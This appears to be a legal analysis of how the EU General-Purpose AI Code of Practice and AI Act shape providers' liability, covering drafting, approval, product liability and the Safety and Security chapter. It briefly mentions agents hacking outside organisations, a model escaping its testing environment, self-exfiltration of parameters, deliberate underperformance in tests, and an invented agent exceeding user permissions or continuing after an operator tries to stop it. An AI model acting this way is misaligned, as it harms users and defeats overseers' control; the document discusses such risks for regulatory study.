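# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may shape liability for model providers that follow it

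## What the AI Act asks of model providers, and the ways they can be held liable

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts wrote it under Article 56 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. A company that signs the Code or some of its chapters (a signatory) can point to the Code when the Commission asks how it meets its duties under the Act.

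When a signatory's model causes harm, having followed the Code helps the company most with the regulator, because the Act lets companies rely on a code there. It may also help in a negligence case, where the court decides whether the company took reasonable care, because a record of careful testing is some evidence that it did. It helps least where liability is strict, meaning that the company owes compensation for harm even if it was careful.

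### Models, systems and systemic risk

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Large language models are the usual example. The European Commission explains in its Q&A on the Act that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. An AI agent, which is software that takes actions as well as producing text, typically consists of a general-purpose model and the system around it, so the rules for both apply.

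The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no number, but under the Commission's guidelines a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, this is roughly the computation used to train a model with one billion parameters. There may be exceptions for narrow models above this threshold and versatile models below it. The guidelines do not bind courts and concern only the AI Act, so a judge hearing a damages claim under another law need not adopt their interpretation.

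Some general-purpose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission describes this in plain language as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under the Act's legal definition, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

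Nobody can measure such capabilities directly, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the extra duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. Good safeguards are generally not enough, because in the Commission's view a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, though at an acceptable level. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when doing so, which makes this power relevant to agents.

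The definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. In October 2026 the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. Such a model could still be covered, because the duty to assess systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development. The Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

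### Providers, downstream providers and deployers

The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model, and wherever it is headquartered. A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, usually one supplied by someone else. The legal definition also covers companies that build on their own models, so a developer that sells an agent based on its own model is both a model provider and a downstream provider.

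A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A shop that runs an agent to handle its orders is a deployer, but someone who uses the same agent at home to keep track of appointments is not.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models places duties only on providers. A company that modifies another's model can become a provider itself, but the Commission expects this to be rare. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. The duties for models therefore stay with the original developer in most cases where a business adapts a model, although the business may have its own duties for the systems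 it sells.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model comes under Article 53. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, current to July 2026, contains four main duties:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request (the AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models);
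- to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights that owners have reserved;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, and those established outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

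For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, explains that these duties apply whether the provider supplies the model alone or inside a product, and that risk assessment continues after release.

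The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission also expects reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

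Both articles let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body makes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The articles cover the provider's relations with authorities, downstream companies and the public. Neither gives people harmed by a model a right to compensation, so they have to look for one elsewhere.

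### Four routes to liability

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching their duties under the Act, evaluate their models, and restrict those models' access to the market. Fines are capped at 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and they do not compensate people injured by a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter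 #115*).

An injured person can bring a strict product liability claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of carelessness. The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not explicitly mention providers of general-purpose models, but a model inside an agent fits its broad definition of a component. If a defective component causes the damage, the injured person can claim from the component's maker as well as the maker of the finished product.

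Only damage suffered by natural persons counts under the directive, and it must be death or personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, does not by itself trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press article on companies that sell agents under their own brand, makes the same distinction between harm to people and lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Older products stay under the previous directive, from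 1985.

Fault-based claims require intent or carelessness and are governed mainly by national law. They matter most to claimants whom the directive leaves out, such as a company that has lost sales, though national systems differ in how readily they compensate pure economic loss. Some also allow claims for breach of a protective statute, meaning a rule meant to protect particular people or interests, so it matters whether the AI Act contains such rules. A customer may also have a contract claim. The EU has no common set of fault rules for AI. The Commission proposed one in 2022 and later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

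Authors, publishers and other rights-holders can bring copyright claims, typically over the copying of their works to train a model. They can do so even if nothing the model did hurt anyone. The Code's Copyright chapter has five measures, one of which commits signatories to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) report that rights-holders object that robots.txt gives them too few options. A signatory could follow the chapter and still be sued by a rights-holder who argues that copyright law required more.

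### Why compensation law remains mostly national

The AI Act is a regulation, so its text applies directly in every member state, and the Commission enforces the same Articles 53 and 55 against a provider wherever in the EU its customers are. A directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each then writes the necessary rules into its own law. The central article of the Product Liability Directive begins "Member States shall ensure", and an injured person will normally sue under the national statute that implements the directive.

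Under this directive, member states may not keep or introduce rules stricter or milder than its own, except where it allows them to. But they decide how to calculate compensation, and injured people can claim for pain and suffering only as far as national law provides for it, so two people with the same injury from the same agent could receive different sums in Spain and Sweden.

Beyond defective products, the EU has legislated on compensation only in some areas. It has had product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and justified them on the ground that differing national laws could distort competition and obstruct trade in goods. The 2024 directive expressly preserves contractual claims, and non-contractual claims on grounds other than a defect, under national rules. A provider therefore faces one law on fines, closely matched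 national laws on defective products, and a separate law of negligence in each legal system where people can sue it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a signatory with an annual turnover of €20 billion starts selling an AI agent under its own name in the EU in January 2027. The agent runs on the company's own model, which has systemic risk. The agent handles files, calendars and online accounts within permissions that each user sets.

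In testing before release, the agent exceeded its permissions in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, changing or deleting something the user had not allowed it to touch. Customers run 20 million sessions a month, so the company can expect about 200 such events a month. The company recorded the rate in its Model Report, where signatories tell the AI Office how they assessed and reduced a model's risks, and judged the risk acceptable.

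In one event, the agent corrupts a home user's medication schedule. She takes the wrong doses, and her medical costs and lost earnings come to €80,000. The agent also deletes her family photographs, which cost €3,000 to restore. In another, the agent halts a shop's online orders, and the shop loses €200,000 in sales, although none of its property is damaged.

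## How a code of practice is drafted, signed and approved

The company in the example can rely on the Code because Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the article's text. The AI Office must encourage and facilitate such codes, and must aim to ensure that they cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code should state its objectives and contain commitments or measures that serve them, and participating companies should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done. The article does not specify who writes a code or require a vote on it. The AI Office had to work out the rest of the process itself in 2024 and 2025, and it missed its deadline.

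Codes of practice entered the Act only during the closing negotiations. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and when the Council and the Parliament added some, neither suggested codes of practice. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments objected to untested binding rules and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct until European standards were ready. This apparently led the negotiators to include codes of practice, though they published no record. When the Code came out, the Commission had not yet requested the harmonised standard meant to replace it.

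### From the first call to the final text

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society organisations needed a presence there, while academics needed only relevant expertise. At the same time, the Office opened a consultation on what the Code should contain. The consultation closed on 18 September and drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September, which was held online, like almost all the meetings.

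The AI Office divided the work among four groups: one for transparency and copyright, one for assessing systemic risk, one for reducing that risk by technical means, and one for reducing it through company governance. The drafters then published three drafts and a final version. The survey figures in the table come from the drafters' opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

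| Published | Form | Content and response |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | One document of 36 pages | Measures and sub-measures; 354 survey replies |
| 19 December 2024 | One document of 66 pages | Commitments, measures and performance indicators; 336 survey replies |
| 11 March 2025 | Four documents | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk; no performance indicators |
| 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | 12 commitments, ten of them in the Safety and Security chapter |

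The second draft came only five weeks after the first. The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025, but the chairs postponed it to incorporate more feedback and make the text more legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an analysis from early that year. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, and the final text came out ten weeks late. Missing the deadline carried no penalty, but it left providers 23 days between the final Code's publication and the start of the duties it was meant to explain.

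One working group initially covered both transparency and copyright, although the open-source exemption covers only the documentation duties. By the third draft, the two subjects had separate documents, and the three groups on systemic risk had merged their work into one. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had recommended a similar split, with separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk, so that drafters could agree on the easier subjects without waiting for the harder ones. The AI Office had planned to appoint someone to keep the groups' texts consistent, but never did. The Code therefore came out as three chapters by different authors, and it became unclear whether it was one code or three, which later mattered for signing.

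The Code does not cover the summary of training content, although Article 56 lists it as something a code should cover. The AI Office instead wrote a template for the summary, after showing participants its preliminary ideas once. Providers must use the template whether or not they sign the Code.

### Who wrote the Code, and who could influence it

Thirteen people led the drafting, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. The AI Office chose all thirteen for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interest in the outcome. It did not pay them, and it bound them to confidentiality about the drafting until July 2030. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and more than half worked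 at institutions outside the EU. Only those responsible for copyright were lawyers, so no lawyer led the drafting of the chapter that courts may one day use as a measure of reasonable care.

Participants did not have to reach consensus on the code. European standards bodies do have to, and under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, industry writes its own codes of conduct. Article 56 has no comparable rule for codes of practice, and the AI Office set the process up as a consultation in which participants commented and the chairs decided what to do with the comments. The chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and on some points they did. A consensus rule might well have produced no code at all, since model developers and rights-holders were in the same process and had nine months to finish.

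In practice the chairs had less freedom than this suggests. They needed a text that the large developers would sign, because a code without signatories is of little use. They also needed the Commission to accept it, because signing a code that the authorities find inadequate brings no legal benefit. Within 22 days of the code's publication on 10 July, 26 companies had signed it and the Commission had endorsed it, so the main disagreements had probably been settled beforehand. Civil society groups could argue with the chairs, but they could not put pressure on them by threatening to withhold a signature or endorsement.

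The AI Office had the widest influence of any public body. It selected the chairs, framed the questions in the first consultation, ran the timetable and gave legal advice on the drafts. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, mostly advised. It set up its group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, when drafting was already under way. National supervisory authorities played no part, since hardly any were operating yet. Article 56 does not mention the European Parliament, but the drafters consulted its working group on the AI Act in every round.

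Providers had closer access than the other participants. The chairs held workshops for providers alone. Everyone else met the chairs as a group only in four plenaries, where few people got to speak. In April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

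Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the same two groups were also taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, because they believed that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Others objected to who saw the text and when. According to Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, the leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version.

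One reply to these complaints is that Article 56 distinguishes providers, whom the AI Office may invite "to participate" in drawing up a code, from civil society, academia and others, who "may support the process". Only providers are subject to the duties in Articles 53 and 55, only they can sign, and they know most about how their models work. The chairs were also free to meet anyone else who asked. These are fair reasons for holding the workshops but poor reasons for showing the latest text to some participants and not others, because nothing in Article 56 gives providers the right to see it first.

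It is harder to tell how far lobbying changed the content. The drafters removed the performance indicators and reduced the commitments on systemic risk from sixteen to ten, but merging commitments does not necessarily weaken them, and the chairs had said in March that they were trying to simplify the text. Still, some of the companies following the Code helped to shape it, which bears on whether the law should reward companies for following it.

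### Signing all of the Code, part of it or none of it

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 17 July. To sign, a company sends the AI Office a form signed by someone senior enough to bind it. Its signature signals that it intends to follow the Code. Any current or potential provider of a general-purpose model can sign. There is no deadline, but the AI Office asked existing providers to sign before 1 August so that it would know who the signatories were when the duties began to apply on 2 August. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the first 26 signatories.

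In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission (2025) accepted that companies might need time to implement some measures, such as those on cybersecurity. It said the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them.

Article 56 lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which in practice means signing the Transparency and Copyright chapters. They may add the Safety and Security chapter if they say which of their models it will cover. The Act has no rule for companies that want to sign only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would do this (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

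The Commission allowed xAI to sign the Code without its transparency and copyright chapters, so in practice the three chapters now work as separate codes. A provider that leaves out a chapter cannot use the Code to show that it meets the duties covered there, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets the rules on those two subjects. Whether the Act allows partial signature is debatable, because the signature form refers to the Code as a whole and the Commission had always spoken of a single code. A court case is unlikely, however, since partial signature suits the companies and the Commission has agreed to it.

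If the company in the example had signed only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did, it could still use the Code to show how it assessed the risk that its agent would exceed its permissions. It would need other evidence for its technical documentation and copyright policy. Neither the home user nor the shop is a party to the Code, and their claims would not depend on which chapters the company had signed.

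Meta had announced before August that it would not sign. That breaks no rule, but Meta must show compliance in some other way. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it remains bound by Articles 53 and 55, and a court could still look at the tests and reports it produced while following the Code.

The European Commission's list of signatories has shrunk from 28 names plus xAI in an earlier version to 21 plus xAI in the latest, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The 21 include the large American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, as well as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Eight names have gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission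 does not say there whether the eight withdrew or it removed them. None of the eight is a well-known developer of large models, so the Code still covers most of the leading Western developers. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### What it meant for a code to be "approved"

Signing the Code does little for a provider unless the Code has official standing. Articles 53 and 55 refer to an "approved" code, but until 2026 it was unclear what counted as approval, because Article 56(6) contained two procedures. Under the first, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their finding. Under the second, the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, a binding measure that in this case would have needed to go through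 a committee of member state representatives.

The Commission relied on the adequacy assessment. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the Code remained subject to monitoring and possible adaptation, and that the AI Board was to issue its own assessment. The Board also found the Code adequate.

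On a literal reading of Article 56(6), this was not enough, because the article used "approve" only in connection with an implementing act. The Commission had also suggested in an FAQ that companies could use the Code to demonstrate compliance once it had approved the Code by implementing act. No such act existed in August 2025, so if this reading was right, the signatories had committed themselves to a code that they could not yet rely on to demonstrate compliance.

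The alternative was to treat a code as approved once the authorities had found it adequate. The Commission took this position in its guidelines of July 2025, and this reading fits the article better. A published assessment is enough to give companies that choose to sign a modest advantage, but a measure that could affect companies outside the Code needs a more demanding procedure. Similarly, under the GDPR, a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission can then decide separately whether to give it general validity.

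Nobody had established what "general validity" would do under the AI Act. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares it to German labour law, where the state can extend a collective agreement to employers who never signed it. If general validity worked the same way under the AI Act, an implementing act would have made the Code binding on every provider, including Meta. The article also considers a narrower meaning, borrowed from the GDPR, in which the act would only have confirmed that the Code counts throughout the EU. It finds this hard to reconcile with the AI Act, because the Commission already supervises model providers across the EU and there are no separate national regulators to coordinate. A third possibility was that the Code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance.

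The uncertainty affected the decision to sign. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned that some companies might deliberately stay out, expecting the AI Office to first pursue signatories that broke their promises. The power to extend the Code to non-signatories would have been a way to deal with these companies, but it also made the Code harder to call voluntary, since a company that refused to sign could later be bound anyway.

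### The rule since the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became Regulation 2026/1744, replaced Article 56(6) and removed the power to give a code general validity through an implementing act. Osborne Clarke's version still shows the deleted words, marked in colour, so a reader who copies the text without the colours could easily mistake them for current law.

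Under the rule now in force, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment. The Board used to be a joint assessor, but the decision now belongs to the Commission. The Commission and the Board must also regularly monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives and whether the code contributes to the proper application of the Act.

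Recital 41 of the Omnibus explains the change. Codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so the European Parliament and Council saw no strict need for an implementing act to approve them. The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes that have been assessed as adequate. This confirms the Commission's reading from July 2025, although Article 55 still uses the word "approved". In the text of 8 July 2026, the recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, but the correct reference must be Article 55(2).

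A signatory of an adequate code can offer its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the Commission still has to judge whether the provider complied. A harmonised standard, by contrast, creates a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that a provider that meets the standard has met the corresponding duties until somebody shows otherwise. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* wrongly stated in 2025 that signatories of an adequate code would also enjoy this presumption.

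The Omnibus left one fallback in place. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may issue common rules for Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if it finds a code inadequate. These rules would bind all providers, including those that had not signed a code. This gave companies a reason to cooperate during the drafting, because the likely alternative to a code they had influenced was rules written by the Commission.

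Neither condition for imposing common rules is met at present, because the drafters finished in time and the Commission found the Code adequate. It is less clear whether the Commission could impose such rules if it later found the Code inadequate. Article 56(9) refers to the assessment under paragraph 6, which provides for regular monitoring, and this suggests that it could. Someone opposing the rules might reply that the power was meant only for a failure in the summer of 2025, since the sentence begins with a date that summer. The result is a little odd, because the Commission can no longer extend an adequate code to companies that refuse it, but may be able to bind them all if it finds the code inadequate.

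### Is the Code part of EU law?

The adequacy assessment arguably made the Code part of EU law, as well as allowing providers to rely on it. If so, the Court of Justice of the European Union may be able to settle what the Code means, because national courts can ask it to interpret EU law and other courts in the EU then follow its answer. If the Code is only a text that some companies have chosen to follow, each national court may have to interpret it alone. Courts in two countries could then disagree on whether the company in the example applied the Code correctly when it accepted one unauthorised action in every 100,000 sessions.

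The closest precedent is James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (C-613/14), which the Court of Justice decided in October 2016. A builder had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt in a Dublin youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued for breach of contract. The dispute involved a European standard for this kind of rock, written by a private standards body, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it.

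The Court held that it could, because the harmonised standard formed part of EU law. The standard implemented a directive, and the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work on it. The standard also had legal effects once the Commission had published a reference to it in the Official Journal. In the Court's view, it had those effects even though manufacturers could prove compliance by other means.

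Much of this applies to the Code. The AI Office started and ran the drafting and chose the drafters, so the Commission was, if anything, more closely involved in the text than it is in most standards. The Code sets out practical ways to meet duties in a regulation, and providers could rely on it only after an official assessment. Its voluntary status does not rule out the comparison, since the standard in James Elliott was also voluntary.

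The comparison is weaker on legal effect. Products that met the Irish standard were presumed fit for use. The Code has never offered such a presumption, and its third draft states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission assessed the Code in an opinion, which is not binding under the EU treaties. In Recital 41, in place since July 2026, the legislature also describes the effect of codes as limited and gives that as a reason not to approve them formally.

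James Elliott therefore does not settle whether the Code is law. A court could extend the ruling to the Code because the Code also has a legal effect, though a limited one, and Articles 53 and 55 expressly provide for it. It could also conclude that the standard was law because of the presumption. The Omnibus has probably made the second reading easier to defend, although it also confirmed that providers may rely on an adequate code.

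The Court of Justice might be able to interpret the Code even if it is not law. In Grimaldi (C-322/88, 1989), it held that it can interpret non-binding acts of EU institutions, and that national courts must take recommendations into account when these help to interpret other rules. The Commission's assessment of the Code is an act of an EU institution, so a national court could ask the Court of Justice what the Commission endorsed when it found the Code adequate. That would bring much of the Code's content before the Court.

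Another part of James Elliott matters more to people suing over an injury. The Court held that the Irish courts did not have to apply the presumption when deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality, as Irish sales law required. The directive aimed to remove obstacles to trade in construction products and did not harmonise contract law. So even a harmonised standard, which carries more weight than the Code, did not decide what a seller owed its customer. The case concerned a contract, and other kinds of claim have their own rules. Still, a provider that wants to rely on the Code to defend itself in court gains little from proving that the Code is part of EU law.

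### Updates, and the second code

The AI Office has said it will review the Code at least every two years. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027, six months after the company in the example begins to sell its agent. The Office may propose changes to reflect new technology, changing risks or experience with the Act, and it can issue guidance between reviews. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently.

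An update does not automatically bind existing signatories. The AI Office will send them the new text and invite them to sign again, but the status of a company that prefers the old one is unclear. The Commission would presumably have to assess the new version under Article 56(6), and could then decide that the 2025 text no longer adequately covered the duties. In a negligence case, a company still following the 2025 text in 2029 would have a weaker claim to have taken reasonable care if a newer version required more.

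The AI Office used almost the same method for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, work began in September 2025 with six independent experts and more than 187 participants, and took three rounds of consultation. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duties it covers began to apply. The code is now designed to allow partial signature, with separate sections for companies that provide generative AI systems and those that use them, and each company signs the section relevant to it. The drafters also distinguished legally required measures from purely voluntary ones. The Omnibus applies the same assessment procedure to this code, and the Commission can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

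## Carrying out the Code's risk analysis and mitigation

A company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agrees to follow a procedure for managing systemic risk, set out in ten commitments. It writes general rules, applies them to each model before release, and reports the results to the AI Office. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

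Apart from deadlines, the chapter contains few fixed numbers. Many of its measures call for methods that are "appropriate" or "state of the art". An appropriate method is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. State of the art means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which is a higher standard than the best practice that providers already accept. A company can therefore fail to meet this standard if it keeps using the same methods while researchers develop better tests. It will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

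Suppose the model in the example first reaches the market with the agent, on Monday 11 January 2027. The company has a turnover of €20 billion, so it cannot use the simpler rules for small and mid-sized firms.

### Writing the Framework

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which contains its rules for all its models with systemic risk. In it, the company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has now. It also names the stages of development at which it will run quick extra tests, and explains whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to release a model.

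The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. In the example, the deadline is 28 December 2026. The company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

A well-written Framework is weak evidence of care, because a company can borrow most of it from published examples. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework*, a draft by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a hypothetical developer might write and draws mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It matters more whether the company's rules fit its own models and whether its staff follow them.

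*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the Frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company could score poorly and still comply with the Code, because the Code's standard is the state of the art in AI safety rather than the level of assurance expected of a nuclear plant. The ratings also assess companies' commitments, so a high score would not show that a company had kept them.

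The company's own reviews are more revealing. The company must check whether its rules still suit its models at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if something suggests the Framework is no longer adequate. It must also list each time it broke the rules, with the reasons, and record every change to the Framework and the reason for it. If it relaxed a limit a week before releasing a model that would have exceeded the old limit, the record would show this.

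### Identifying systemic risks

For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a two-track process, in which four risks form a mandatory minimum:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps cause attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
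- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

On the other track, the company lists further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It decides which of them are systemic by applying the AI Act's three conditions, which concern advanced capabilities, impact on the EU market and spread at scale. Other features point towards systemic risk, such as harm that happens fast or is hard to reverse.

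The company has a lot of discretion in deciding which risks are systemic. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the drafters disagreed considerably over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to others, such as those to fundamental rights, which may be more likely to affect vulnerable people now. The descriptions of the four mandatory risks hardly mention fundamental rights. A company must still consider risks to those rights, but it may conclude that they are not systemic and do nothing more about them.

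The fault in the example could come up on both tracks. When an agent exceeds its permissions, people have failed, in a small way, to direct it reliably, so a careful company would count the test results as evidence about loss of control. But a loss-of-control analysis mainly covers what happens if people cannot stop a model. Damage to users' files and accounts is a different risk, and the company has to decide whether that is systemic too.

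The company could argue either way about whether this is a systemic risk. The agent has many users, can use tools and acts with little supervision, all of which the chapter lists as possible sources of systemic risk. But much weaker software can also delete the wrong file, so the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models, and about 200 scattered events a month are unlikely to have a significant impact on the EU market. The argument against is stronger, because a risk must meet all three of the chapter's conditions to count as systemic. The company can therefore leave it off its list of systemic risks in good faith, provided it explains why. However, it could not honestly leave the fault out of its analysis, because it must take account of what it knows about the model.

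For each risk it identifies, the company also writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One such scenario might involve an agent with administrator rights that keeps working after its operator tries to stop it.

### Testing and estimating each risk

The company gathers general information about each risk, such as past incidents and published research, and then tests the model. The tests must be accurate, repeatable and a good guide to how the model behaves in actual use. Testers have to bring out the model's full abilities and minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most risks and methods.

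The tests must also match how customers will use the model, with equivalent tools and surrounding software. The European Commission includes this rule among the parts of the chapter that deal with agents, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The company in the example would have to test the model with files, calendars and accounts to work with, because tests in a chat window would not be enough.

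Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The second is for a company that has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the example, the company cannot use the first exception by comparing the new model with its older chatbot, because an agent that can change files creates new ways for things to go wrong.

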